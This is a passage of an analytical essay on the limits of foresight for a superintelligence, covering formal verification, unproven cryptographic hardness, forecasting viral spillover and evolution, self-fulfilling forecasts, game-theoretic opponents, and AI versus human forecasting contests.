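The specification can be wrong too. Symbolic Software's *Cryspen Series* (2026), a critique of Cryspen, examines the company's verified code for ML-KEM, a new encryption standard. Since August 2024, the formal specification had described a slightly different function from the official standard. The proof checker didn't detect that the code and the specification disagreed, because the developers had set it to assume that they matched. Even a complete proof would only have shown that the code computed the wrong function.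 Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* notes that Firefox and Linux use code from an earlier verified library, which has also benefited from ordinary reviews and testing.

This division of labor is encouraging for anyone who wants to use a superintelligence's proofs without trusting it. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI invents nonsense while writing a proof, because a small, verified checker will reject any invalid proof. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) add in *The proof is in the spec* that the difficult part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. People could skip the 180 million lines of proof, but would still need to understand the statement they prove and judge whether it describes what they want.

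### Codes that nobody has proved secure

A proof can show that an encryption program computes the right function, but it can't yet show that the function is hard to undo. The one-time pad, an old method, is an exception. It combines a message with a random key of the same length that is never reused. In 1949 Claude Shannon published a proof that intercepting a message encrypted this way reveals nothing except its length, even to someone with unlimited computing power. If the hidden word has five letters, one key would turn the intercepted text into "north" and another into "south", and both keys are equally likely. The drawback is that the two sides must first exchange a secret key as long as all the messages they will ever send.

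Nearly all practical encryption uses short keys and relies on the difficulty of some mathematical problem. Even a proof of P ≠ NP would not show that this encryption is secure, because it needs problems that are hard on average, not just in the worst case. We believe these problems are hard on average because experts have tried to break the encryption and failed.

HAWK, a method for digital signatures, had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard that would resist quantum computers. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that its model Claude Mythos Preview had helped find, which effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Because key strength is an exponent, halving it cuts the work of an attack by far more than half. A data center that tests $10^{21}$ keys per second would need about 11 billion years to try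 $2^{128}$ keys, but only a fiftieth of a second to try $2^{64}$. No system in production used HAWK.

The cryptographer Matthew Green notes in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) that a full attack like this one is extremely easy to check, since anyone can run the code against a weakened version of the scheme. A claim that a scheme is slightly easier to break than people thought may need a formal proof, and experts still have to check that the theorem expresses the claim correctly. Willison (2026) quotes Green's view that this is about the best time for AI to have become good at codebreaking, because the world is just choosing new cryptographic schemes and those that survive will deserve more confidence. Green makes an exception if AI undermines all the hard problems at once.

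On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods. The weaknesses do not affect the new US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They also say that the weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. So people's trust in these algorithms had rested for years on failed attempts to break them, much as theorists' trust in the 3SUM conjecture had rested on failed attempts to refute it.

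The new standards rest on different mathematical problems, but nobody has proved those hard either. A superintelligence could give defenders an earlier warning by attacking codes before criminals do. But replacing a code takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Basu and Sabin report that many organizations don't know which codes they use and may have to replace equipment. A new code also can't protect old messages, because anyone who has recorded the encrypted traffic can read it once they learn to break the old code.

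### Threats without a complete specification

We can prove things about a program because it follows exact, written rules. Some researchers hope to extend such guarantees to the physical world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes a system with three parts: a mathematical model of how an AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof may put an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling it out.

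Dickson, in *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety*, objects that formal verification works by deduction from complete sets of rules, which physics, chemistry and biology don't have. Dickson argues that even with such rules, a prover would rarely have accurate enough data about starting conditions. Omohundro replies that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everyday events, and that engineers have formal models of materials, fluids and circuits. Another commenter answers that the links between the fundamental laws and the engineering models come largely from experiments. Someone who knew only the fundamental theory, and had never seen water freeze, could not predict in detail how it freezes under pressure.

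Dickson's side seems stronger here. Knowing the fundamental laws doesn't make their consequences computable, and a proof about a living cell would have to start from a simplified model that might be wrong. The chance that the model is wrong may add far more risk than the proof allows, as Ord and colleagues argued about risk estimates.

The specification may be an even greater obstacle. A commenter on Dickson's essay accepts that a programmer could prove a program never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that it behaves as intended whatever input it receives. But the programmer could not prove that the program will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server through a series of innocent-looking requests, because that would require a description of every other system on the internet. Proving that a piece of synthetic DNA can't indirectly harm people would be far harder, since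 nobody has a complete description of human biology.

Omohundro has the narrower goal of protecting infrastructure, using software that has no security holes and hardware that does not leak signals. Each specification would therefore describe only the system its designers build, which avoids much of the objection. But another commenter points out that an AI that meant harm could act outside the protected infrastructure.

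A defender can also remove a whole class of threats without listing its members. Rust's rules, for example, prevent most memory errors, including ones that no attacker has thought of exploiting. A water company that disconnects its pump controls from the internet stops every attack that arrives that way. A respirator catches airborne particles regardless of which virus they carry, so its designer doesn't have to consider every possible variant. Each measure blocks something that every threat in the class needs, so the defender only has to understand that one requirement.

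A defender doesn't have to foresee every attack if they can block a step that all the attacks depend on. This doesn't require a complete theory of biology, but it does require confidence that the threat depends on the blocked step. The defender can be wrong about that. Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear site whose control computers had no internet connection, probably after someone carried it in on a USB stick. Pressurized steam kills every known kind of bacteria and virus, and hospitals had used it to sterilize surgical instruments for about a century when Stanley Prusiner described prions in 1982. These misfolded proteins cause fatal brain diseases and can survive ordinary steam sterilization. Hospitals now use harsher treatments for instruments that may carry prions, or throw the instruments away.

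## Viruses: forecasting emergence and evolution

Mutation and natural selection can lead a virus to a defender's weak points without any deliberate search. To foresee a natural pandemic, a forecaster would have to know which animal virus will infect people, whether it will spread among them, and how it will then change. Infection depends on contact with animals and on whether the virus can grow in human cells. Spread depends mostly on how people meet and who is immune. Later evolution depends on which mutations arise and survive.

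### Counting the variants of one protein

SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, enters cells with its spike protein, a chain of 1,273 amino acids. Each of these could change into any of 19 others, so the number of variants with exactly $k$ changes is

$$\binom{1273}{k}\,19^k.$$

The spike protein of SARS-CoV-2 has 24,187 possible single amino-acid substitutions, about 290 million possible pairs and 2.35 trillion triples. The Omicron variant that appeared in late 2021 had more than 30 changes in its spike, and there are about $10^{99}$ possible sets of 30 substitutions.

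The effect of one change often depends on which others are present, which biologists call epistasis. Without epistasis, the effects would add up, and 24,187 measurements would be enough to predict every combination. But two changes that each slow a virus down might speed it up together, and measuring each one alone would not reveal this. In 2022 Alief Moulana, Michael Desai and colleagues measured how strongly all 32,768 combinations of 15 Omicron changes bind to human cells, using only a fragment of the spike, carried by yeast. Some of the changes that help the virus avoid antibodies weakened its binding on their own, but other changes made up for the loss.

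Evolution reaches only a tiny part of this space. Most mutations alter a single letter of the genome, and these mutations can produce only about a third of the 24,187 single amino-acid changes. An infected person's body makes billions of copies of the virus, so most of the changes within reach probably arise in almost every infection. Few are passed on, because a new infection usually starts from a handful of virus particles.

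Chance also decides which variants survive after they reach a second person. Suppose one infected person in ten passes a new variant to 15 others, and the rest pass it to nobody. Each person infects 1.5 others on average, so the variant has what it needs to spread. If it starts in one person, the probability $q$ that it dies out is the smallest solution of

$$q = 0.9 + 0.1\,q^{15},$$

which is about 94 percent. Once 50 people carry the variant, the probability falls to about 4 percent. A forecaster who understood the virus perfectly would still not know whether its first carrier was about to infect 15 people or none, but could be fairly confident after a few dozen cases.

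### Which animal viruses will infect people

Scientists have described only a small fraction of the viruses in mammals and birds. Estimates of the total range from tens of thousands to more than a million. Supporters of a systematic catalog hope to find most of the dangerous viruses before they cause an outbreak, train computer models to recognize them, and test vaccines against whole groups of related viruses. The Global Virome Project, proposed in 2018, would have spent about $1.2 billion over ten years on such a catalog.

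Edward Holmes, Andrew Rambaut and Kristian Andersen, who study how viruses evolve, objected the same year. In extracts from their article in KFF's *Disease Outbreak Prevention Funding Should Go Toward Human Surveillance*, they accept that surveys of animal viruses would advance the study of viral diversity, but expect them to be "of little practical value" against new diseases. They wanted the money spent on real-time surveillance of people, with genetic sequencing available where outbreaks are most likely.

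Searching for viruses in animals has so far rarely identified human threats before an outbreak. *What is the relationship between viral prospecting in animals and medical countermeasure development?* (Aatresh and Lipsitch, 2024) reviews PREDICT, a US program that ran from 2009 to 2020. PREDICT collected more than 500,000 samples, mainly from over 70,000 animals, and detected more than 800 new viruses. Only one of these is known to cause disease in people, and the teams found it while helping to investigate a human outbreak. Of the roughly 250 viruses known to infect people, scientists had isolated just 11 from animals or insects before the first recorded human outbreak. One of the 11, Zika, was discovered in 1947 but still had no licensed vaccine when Aatresh and Lipsitch wrote.

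A supporter could reply that PREDICT sampled too little to be a fair test of a nearly complete catalog, and that it also trained laboratories to watch for known viruses. Users of such a catalog would still need a way to identify the dangerous viruses. Mollentze, Babayan and Streicker (2021), in *Identifying and prioritizing potential human-infecting viruses from their genome sequences*, trained a model on one genome from each of 861 virus species. Given a virus that infects people and one that isn't known to, the model scores the first higher 77 percent of the time, versus 50 percent for guessing. A laboratory that tested the viruses in the model's order would find half of those that infect people after testing 23 percent of the list, compared with about 40 percent if it ranked them by their relationship to known human viruses.

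That saves much laboratory work but leaves a long list of candidates. By one estimate, mammals carry 40,000 viruses, of which 10,000 could infect people. At its usual setting, the model catches about 70 percent of the viruses that infect people and wrongly flags about 30 percent of the others. If it did equally well on all 40,000, it would flag nearly 16,000, more than half of them wrongly. The correctly flagged viruses would include many that never reach a person and others that infect people without harming them.

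Some accuracy scores overstate how well a tool can predict. SpillOver, a public tool that ranks wildlife viruses by risk, distinguished human viruses from others 94 percent of the time by the same measure. Budeski and Lipsitch (2025), in *Focusing a viral risk ranking tool on prediction*, noticed that eight of its 31 risk factors depended on whether a virus had already infected people or spread among them. Without those eight, that figure fell to 73 percent.

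The models also rely on resemblance to known viruses. Reddy, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *An improved dataset for predicting mammal infecting viruses from genetic sequence information*, tested eight models on an updated dataset. The models scored 78 percent on average when the training and test viruses came from a similar mix of families, but 50 percent, the same as guessing, when no family appeared in both sets. Viruses probably don't all share a common ancestor, so what a model learns from one family may apply little to another. The next pandemic will more likely come from a familiar family, where the models do better. However, Kawasaki, Suzuki and Hamada (2025), in *Hidden challenges in evaluating spillover risk of zoonotic viruses using machine learning models*, found that such models still had trouble flagging some lineages, including SARS-CoV-2.

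A better algorithm would not make up for the shortage of data. According to Wille, Geoghegan and Holmes (2021), in *How accurately can we assess zoonotic risk?*, known viruses probably make up less than 1 percent of those in vertebrates, and scientists have concentrated on those that cause disease. In 2008 about 90 percent of known fish viruses made fish ill, but by 2020, after researchers had sampled many healthy fish, the share was below 20 percent. A model trained on the earlier list would have learned mainly which viruses people had chosen to study. *Infectome Landscape of Rodents and Shrews in Guangdong Province* (2026) shows how hard it is to check a model's risk rankings. A risk model ranked a new anellovirus first, but there is no cell culture or animal model for studying that virus.

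### How far ahead outbreaks are predictable

Most viruses that reach a person probably spread no further. In 2021 Jonathan Pekar and colleagues estimated from simulations that more than two-thirds of introductions of a virus like SARS-CoV-2 would die out without causing a pandemic. Once an outbreak is under way, it follows a more regular course.

Scarpino and Petri (2019), in *On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks*, measured this regularity without assuming any model of the disease. They looked at the order of case counts in successive weeks. Counts of 20, 50 and 30, for example, follow the pattern lowest, highest, middle, which is one of six possible patterns for three weeks. For $d$ weeks there are $d!$ patterns. If pattern $\pi$ makes up a share $p_\pi$ of the record, the permutation entropy is

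$$H = -\frac{1}{\log(d!)}\sum_{\pi} p_\pi \log p_\pi,$$

and they define predictability as $1-H$. It is 1 if cases rise every week, because only one pattern occurs, and 0 if every pattern is equally common, as in random noise.

They applied this to more than 25 years of weekly US records for chlamydia, dengue, gonorrhea, hepatitis A, influenza, measles, mumps, polio and whooping cough. Over the length of a single outbreak, most of the diseases were about as predictable as a standard epidemic model, or more so. Over longer periods all nine became less predictable, each at its own rate. The forecasting horizon was therefore usually longer than one outbreak but shorter than a series of them.

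A longer record normally helps a forecaster learn the rules of a chaotic system, because the rules stay the same. In an epidemic, the rules change as immunity builds up, the virus evolves and people alter their behavior. Measles became less predictable after vaccination began. The decline in cases can't explain this by itself, because the measure of predictability ignores the number of cases. Scarpino and Petri call the result a fundamental barrier, but it applies only to forecasts made from case counts. A forecaster who knows when vaccination will start has information that the counts don't contain.

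Better testing would also help. *Predictability limit of partially observed systems* (2020) repeated the analysis for eight of the diseases with some of the cases removed, and the records became less predictable. Where most infections go undetected, a disease may therefore seem unpredictable because the data are poor.

Another limitation, which matters more to hospitals, is that permutation entropy counts an outbreak that grows every week as perfectly predictable even if nobody knows how fast it will grow. If each infection leads to new ones after five days, and each person infects 1.5 others instead of 1.4, the number of new cases after 100 days will be about four times as high. A forecaster who correctly predicts that an epidemic will grow can therefore still badly misjudge how many beds it will fill.

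### Next winter's influenza

Seasonal influenza is the best test of evolutionary forecasting because health officials need a forecast twice a year. Each February, the World Health Organization recommends strains for the next northern winter's vaccine, because manufacturers need months to produce it.

In 2014 Marta Łuksza and Michael Lässig published a model that predicts how common each group of related influenza viruses will be a year later. If a group makes up a share $x_i$ of the viruses now and has fitness $f_i$, its predicted share is proportional to

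$$x_i\,e^{f_i}.$$

A virus's fitness is higher if it differs from earlier strains at the places antibodies recognize, because fewer people are immune to it. Its fitness is lower if it has many mutations elsewhere, since these often harm the virus. In tests on past seasons of H3N2, one of the main types of influenza, the model correctly predicted 93 percent of the increases and 76 percent of the decreases among the larger groups.

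Barrat-Charlaix, Huddleston and colleagues (2021), in *Limited Predictability of Amino Acid Substitutions in Seasonal Influenza Viruses*, cast doubt on whether results like these had identified what drives the virus's evolution. They followed 120 new H3N2 mutations that had each risen to about 30 percent of the viruses. On average, the mutations then stopped rising, though most should have kept rising if selection was favoring them. Within two months, a mutation's past increase no longer helped predict whether it would rise or fall. Its chance of eventually taking over was about equal to its current share, as it would be if the winner were picked at random from the viruses in circulation.

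Mutations at the antibody sites in Łuksza and Lässig's list took over no more often than others, although the number of probably harmful mutations had some predictive value. Simulated viruses under strong selection were much more predictable than real ones. In the H1N1 type that has circulated since 2009, new mutations took over somewhat more often than chance would predict.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because predicting whether a large group will grow by next year is a different problem from predicting whether one mutation will ever take over. Barrat-Charlaix and colleagues also found that simply taking the most common amino acid at every position chose representative strains as well as a method that tries to estimate fitness from the virus's family tree. A vaccine can therefore match the virus fairly well even if nobody understands why it evolved as it did.

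AI may improve the match further. In 2025 Wenxian Shi, Regina Barzilay and colleagues at MIT presented VaxSeer, which predicts which strains will dominate and how well a candidate vaccine's antibodies will recognize them. In nine of ten past seasons, its choice for H3N2 would have matched the circulating viruses better than the WHO's. For H1N1, it did at least as well as the WHO in six of the ten. The comparison used laboratory antibody tests instead of infections in vaccinated people, so it doesn't show how many illnesses a better match would have prevented.

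The 2025–26 flu season showed the drawback of the long lead time. A new branch of H3N2, subclade K, spread widely several months after the WHO had chosen the Northern Hemisphere vaccine. According to early British estimates, the vaccine was still 70 to 75 percent effective against hospital visits in children, but only 30 to 40 percent effective in adults. Faster vaccine production would have allowed a later choice, whether or not anyone could have predicted subclade K in February.

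### Forecasting variants of SARS-CoV-2

Forecasts for a new virus can't draw on past seasons, but they can usually draw on data from related viruses. *Learning from prepandemic data to forecast viral escape* (Thadani, Gurev and colleagues, 2023) describes EVEscape, which combines a neural network trained on related viruses with information about the viral protein's structure. It gives a mutation a high score if the protein would probably still work, antibodies can reach the mutated position, and the new amino acid differs enough from the old one to disrupt antibody binding. Using only data from before 2020, EVEscape ranked possible mutations in the SARS-CoV-2 spike protein. By May 2023, about half of the top-ranked 10% in the part of the spike that binds to human cells had appeared repeatedly in patients. Laboratory experiments did about as well, but they needed antibodies from people who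 had already been infected or vaccinated.

This is impressive for a forecast made without pandemic data. It would have given vaccine developers a useful list of changes to test. But the other half of the list had not become common, and a list of single changes doesn't show which ones will occur together, or when. Omicron emerged with dozens of changes at once and did not descend from Delta, the dominant variant at the time.

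Later models score whole variants. CoVFit, which Jumpei Ito, Kei Sato and colleagues published in 2025, estimates from the spike's sequence how fast a variant will spread compared with others. It ranked future variants usefully even when they had nearly 15 changes absent from its training data. *Predicting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2024) also uses the early spread of a variant in each country. One week after detection, its model identified about 73 percent of the variants that would cause at least 1,000 cases per million people within three months, and after two weeks about 80 percent. Both models work only after someone has found and sequenced the variant, by which time it has already survived the stage when it was most likely to die out.

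### Can evolution reach the peak?

A forecaster might hope to predict where a virus's evolution will end without working out every step. Biologists picture evolution as a climb on a fitness landscape, where the height of each possible genome represents how well it reproduces. A local peak is a genome that no single mutation would improve. The traditional view is that natural selection reaches a local peak fairly quickly if nothing interferes.

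In 2019 the computer scientist Artem Kaznatcheev showed that evolution can fail to reach a local fitness peak in a reasonable time. On some landscapes with epistasis, finding any local peak is among the hardest problems in a class called PLS, which covers searches that improve a solution by small steps until no small step helps. Most theorists doubt that every problem in PLS can be solved quickly. If they are right, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a local peak on all such landscapes, even if it sometimes accepts harmful mutations. Kaznatcheev also proved that selection acting on one mutation at a time can need exponentially many steps to reach the peak on some simpler landscapes that have only one.

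This limits evolution more than it limits the forecaster. If a virus could not reach a peak in a billion years, forecasters don't need to locate it. Health officials want to know the next few steps, which a computer can examine without finding the end of the climb. The theorem would limit a superintelligence if it had to predict the final result. Alejandro Schäffer and Mihalis Yannakakis proved in 1991 that finding where a given climb ends is PSPACE-complete for a version of Max-Cut in which one station at a time changes frequency. As with Bylander's theorem about planning, the difficulty comes from climbs that may be exponentially long.

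The result also implies that a virus on a hard landscape could keep improving indefinitely, so there would be no final form to prepare a vaccine for. Kaznatcheev points to bacteria as a possible example. *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap* describes Richard Lenski's experiment, which has grown 12 populations of *E. coli* for more than 70,000 generations since 1988. Their fitness has continued to rise in an unchanging environment, though at a slowing rate.

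It is still unknown whether real viruses have hard fitness landscapes, and the theorem may not be needed to explain why influenza keeps evolving. Kaznatcheev's landscape is fixed, but immunity to a successful strain lowers that strain's fitness and so moves the peaks. The virus would have to keep changing even if it could reach each peak quickly.

### Preparing without a precise forecast

More computing would speed up the search through possible variants. A machine that scored a million variants per second would need 27 days to cover all 2.35 trillion combinations of three amino-acid changes in the spike protein. But the scores would be only as accurate as the measurements they were based on, and they would not predict chance events, such as which variant's first carrier happens to infect many people. A superintelligence would probably gain more from choosing which few thousand combinations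 a laboratory should measure next than from scoring them all.

More data from people would help most with detection. Regular sequencing in clinics, farms and markets could reveal a new virus after dozens of cases instead of thousands. At that stage, the virus is already likely to spread but can still be contained. Many countries can't afford this sequencing, and better analysis elsewhere can't make up for the missing samples.

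Even a correct forecast may not save much time. Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but trials and manufacturing took up most of the 11 months before the vaccine reached the public. The quick design relied on years of work on two earlier coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, which scientists had studied because they had already caused outbreaks in people.

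Broad vaccines could make much of the forecasting unnecessary. In 2022 Alexander Cohen, Pamela Bjorkman and colleagues tested a vaccine particle that carries spike fragments from eight coronaviruses. It protected mice and monkeys against the original SARS virus, whose fragment was not among the eight. Designing such a vaccine requires predicting the group of viruses a threat will come from, which is easier than predicting the strain. But the vaccine would not protect against an unfamiliar family, and a virus might evolve to evade it.

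Doctors can vaccinate against measles without predicting how the virus will evolve. The vaccine comes from a virus that doctors isolated in 1954, and it still protects against every known strain, apparently because measles cannot change the parts that antibodies recognize without losing its ability to infect cells.

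## People who respond to forecasts and countermeasures

Unlike a measles virus, people can read a forecast about themselves, and they may then change their plans. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern illustrated the problem with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes flees London on the train to Dover, and his enemy Moriarty follows in a special train. Holmes expects this and gets off early, at Canterbury, while Moriarty continues to Dover. Morgenstern pointed out that a cleverer Moriarty would have stopped at Canterbury too. A Holmes who foresaw that would have stayed on the train, and the two could keep revising their plans this way without end.

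In 1944 Morgenstern and John von Neumann proposed a solution in which both men choose at random. They assumed that catching Holmes is worth 100 to Moriarty, missing him at Canterbury is worth 0, and letting him escape from Dover to the Continent is worth −50. Holmes should then get off at Canterbury 60 percent of the time, and Moriarty should go to Dover 60 percent of the time. Moriarty catches him 48 percent of the time, and neither can improve his average result by thinking harder about the other.

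### Forecasts that come true after publication

Most people who hear a forecast are not trying to defeat the forecaster. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani proved that a forecaster can often allow for the public's reaction, and Herbert Simon proved the same for election forecasts. Let $R(x)$ be the outcome if the forecaster publishes $x$, with both numbers between 0 and 100 percent. The forecast comes true if $x$ is a fixed point, meaning that $R(x) = x$. At least one fixed point exists if small changes in the forecast cause only small changes in the outcome. The outcome can't be lower than the forecast at $x = 0$ or higher at $x = 100$, so the two must be equal somewhere in that range.

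Suppose 40 percent of a city will catch influenza if nobody takes precautions, and each percentage point in the published forecast prevents 0.4 points of infections:

$$R(x) = 40 - 0.4x.$$

If the health agency publishes a forecast of 40 percent, people stay at home and only 24 percent fall ill. If it publishes 24 percent, they relax and 30.4 percent fall ill. The forecast that comes true is 40/1.4, or about 28.6 percent.

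A false forecast can be more useful than an accurate one. In this city, the false forecast of 40 percent prevents more infections than the true one, though people would probably stop believing an agency that exaggerated every winter. In September 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimated that Liberia and Sierra Leone could have 1.4 million Ebola cases by January if nothing changed. Governments sent more help, people changed how they buried the dead, and the whole epidemic ended with fewer than 30,000 reported cases. Nobody knows how much of the difference was due to the forecast. The forecast wasn't wrong, because it only covered what could happen if nothing changed, but a machine that prevents catastrophes would often have a similar record, with far more warnings than disasters.

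Some situations have several fixed points, which are forecasts that come true when published. Suppose a bank has enough cash to pay 30 percent of its depositors. If depositors hear that fewer than 30 percent will withdraw their money, only the 5 percent who need it will do so. If they hear that more than 30 percent will, they all withdraw. Forecasts of 5 percent and 100 percent would both come true, so the forecaster decides which happens by publishing one of them. Since either forecast would be accurate, the choice depends on what the forecaster wants for the depositors.

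In 1965 the philosopher Michael Scriven described a contrarian who learns what a forecaster expects him to do and does the opposite, so no published forecast about him comes true. Publishing a probability doesn't help if he leaves town whenever the forecast gives a less than 50 percent chance that he will, and otherwise stays. His response jumps from one extreme to the other, so the theorem doesn't apply. Crowds are easier to forecast. If a million contrarians had different thresholds, spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, a forecaster could correctly announce that half of them would leave.

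A forecaster can also keep the prediction about a single contrarian secret, in a sealed envelope. Scriven argued that even this would fail if the contrarian had the same data and could repeat the calculation. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that his argument assumed too much, because the forecaster and the contrarian can't both have enough time to finish predicting each other. A superintelligence might therefore predict a human contrarian in secret, but it could not count on doing so with a machine as fast as itself.

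### Learning from people who react

The theorem shows that a true forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it without knowing $R$. One way is to publish a forecast, see what happens, and use the result as the next forecast. In the influenza example, this gives 40, 24, 30.4, 27.8 and 28.9, which approach the true forecast. If people react more strongly, so that each point in the forecast prevents 1.5 points of infections until none remain, the true forecast is 16 percent. But an agency that starts at 15 gets 17.5, then 13.75, then 19.4, and eventually alternates between 0 and 40.

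*Performative Prediction* (2020), by Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic and colleagues, extends this to machine learning. A lender's model, for example, affects how loan applicants describe themselves, and this changes the data on which the lender trains the next model. Repeated retraining settles down if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the data shift when the model changes, $\gamma$ measures how sharply the error grows as the model moves away from the best one, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the slope of the error responds to changes in the data. For squared errors in the influenza example, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so the condition is that a one-point change in the forecast changes the outcome by less than one point.

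Greater intelligence helps here. A forecaster that suspects how people react can avoid the oscillation by publishing a value between the last forecast and the last outcome. For a single number, it can also find the fixed point, the forecast that stays accurate after people react to it, by repeated halving, which narrows the range about a millionfold in 20 steps. But this requires trying out forecasts, which nobody can do 20 times for a rare catastrophe. People may also react differently once they notice that the agency is allowing for their reactions.

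### Opponents

In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they don't. A smuggler choosing between two ports plays the same game against an inspector who can search only one. If she chooses by tossing a fair coin that the inspector can't observe, the inspector will catch her half the time, whether the inspector is a beginner or a superintelligence with unlimited computing power.

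People are bad at choosing at random without a coin. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger of Bell Labs built a simple machine that looked for patterns in its opponents' choices, and it won about 53 percent of nearly 10,000 rounds against staff and visitors. A superintelligence would presumably do better, so its opponents would have good reason to use a coin.

The defender can randomize too. Since 2007, police at Los Angeles International Airport have used software by Milind Tambe and colleagues that chooses the times and places of checkpoints partly at random. An attacker who watches for weeks can't tell where the next checkpoint will be, so the police can protect the airport without predicting anyone's choices.

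Such plans rely on finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing their own strategy alone. An equilibrium is easy to compute in two-player games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding one in other games is PPAD-complete. PPAD contains problems in which a solution always exists but may lie at the end of an exponentially long path. Their proof covered games with three or more players, and Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended it to two. Most theorists believe no fast method can solve all such games.

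A forecaster who publishes thousands of related numbers, such as the infections expected in every town, faces the same difficulty. Finding a fixed point for all of them at once is also PPAD-complete in general, although repeatedly adjusting the forecast for people's reactions works when those reactions are weak enough. However, the theorem is only limited evidence against foresight, because the forecaster needs to predict what people will actually do. If no computer can find a game's equilibrium, the players probably haven't found it either, and they may just be following a habit.

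In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that perfectly rational players of one game almost always fail to learn to predict each other from past moves, even if they play forever. The game is a version of matching pennies in which small random amounts alter the payoffs, and each player knows only their own payoffs. A player who could predict the other's next move would almost always have one better reply, because an exact tie between the two options is very unlikely, and would choose it with certainty. That would make the player predictable, so an opponent who had also learned to predict would win.

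In 2008 David Wolpert found a limit on prediction that doesn't depend on payoffs or computing power. He defined an inference device as any physical system that someone can set up to answer a yes-or-no question about the world. Suppose two such devices, A and B, can each take any question, whatever the other is working on. Someone asks A whether B's answer will be yes, and asks B whether A's answer will be no. If A is right, the two answers are the same, and if B is right, they differ, so one of them must be wrong. Two superintelligences therefore can't each predict everything about the other, though both could still be right about nearly every question that matters.

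Opponents also respond to countermeasures. In 1993 Walter Enders and Todd Sandler studied what happened after airports installed metal detectors in the 1970s. Hijackings fell sharply, but other kinds of hostage-taking increased. Terrorists can look for whatever a defense does not cover, just as attackers search software for flaws. Forecasting the effect of a defense therefore includes forecasting what opponents will try next.

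### Predicting the lives of children

Forecasts about people can fail even when nobody reacts to them. In the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families when the children were 15, including school grades, eviction and a parent's loss of a job. The data covered 4,242 families and included nearly 13,000 variables from birth to age nine. The teams could see the outcomes for half of the families and predicted the rest.

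The organizers measured accuracy with $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predicting the average every time. The best entries reached about 0.2 for grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. Many teams used complex machine learning, but the best entries were only slightly more accurate than a simple statistical model with four variables that an expert had chosen.

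This is good evidence that more sophisticated methods add little to those data. It is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could predict, because there were only about 2,100 training examples and the surveys missed much about the families' lives. In 2024 Ian Lundberg and colleagues published interviews with 40 of the families, which showed that some errors came from things the surveys had not measured and others from events after the last survey. More detailed data would help with unmeasured factors but not always with later events. For example, a survey of a nine-year-old could not have recorded a death that would disrupt the child's schoolwork five years later.

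### AI and human forecasters

Questions in forecasting contests cover public events such as elections, wars and company results. The Metaculus Cup, run by the website Metaculus, is open to people and machines. An AI first reached its top ten in September 2025, finishing eighth of 549, according to Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *Computers are beating humans at predicting future outcomes* (2025). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, Robert de Neufville (2026) reports that another AI came third in spring 2026. He had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close. An AI won the Cup for the first time in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026).

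Rankings in the Cup can mislead. The contest in which an AI came eighth had only 60 questions, and most of its entrants were amateurs. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in spring 2026, but also 33rd among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions.

A separate comparison uses professional forecasters. Ben Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares a team of ten with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean that they did equally well:

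| Season | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The professionals' lead over the bots in summer 2026 was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four individual professionals still beat every bot, but professionals held six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before.

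Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) describes a similar tie with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier contests. One AI system ranked above them on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated from those. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects that this compares improving AI systems with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells human forecasts. Wilson's comparison, however, uses current human forecasts and also found a tie.

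### A ceiling or a crossing point

A tie between people and machines could mean that both are close to the limit of what anyone can predict. It could also mean that machines are still improving and have just caught up with people, whose accuracy is staying the same. Contests can't easily distinguish these cases because, as Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* explains, they only rank forecasters against each other. Scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so even a perfect score may not be impressive.

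Suppose an event has a 70 percent chance of happening, given all the information that anyone could obtain. The usual score squares the difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecaster who says 70 percent gets an average error of 0.21, and one who says 60 percent gets 0.22. It would take about 340 such questions to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. People could therefore be close to the best possible accuracy without anyone knowing, and a superintelligence that reached it might look only slightly better than they do.

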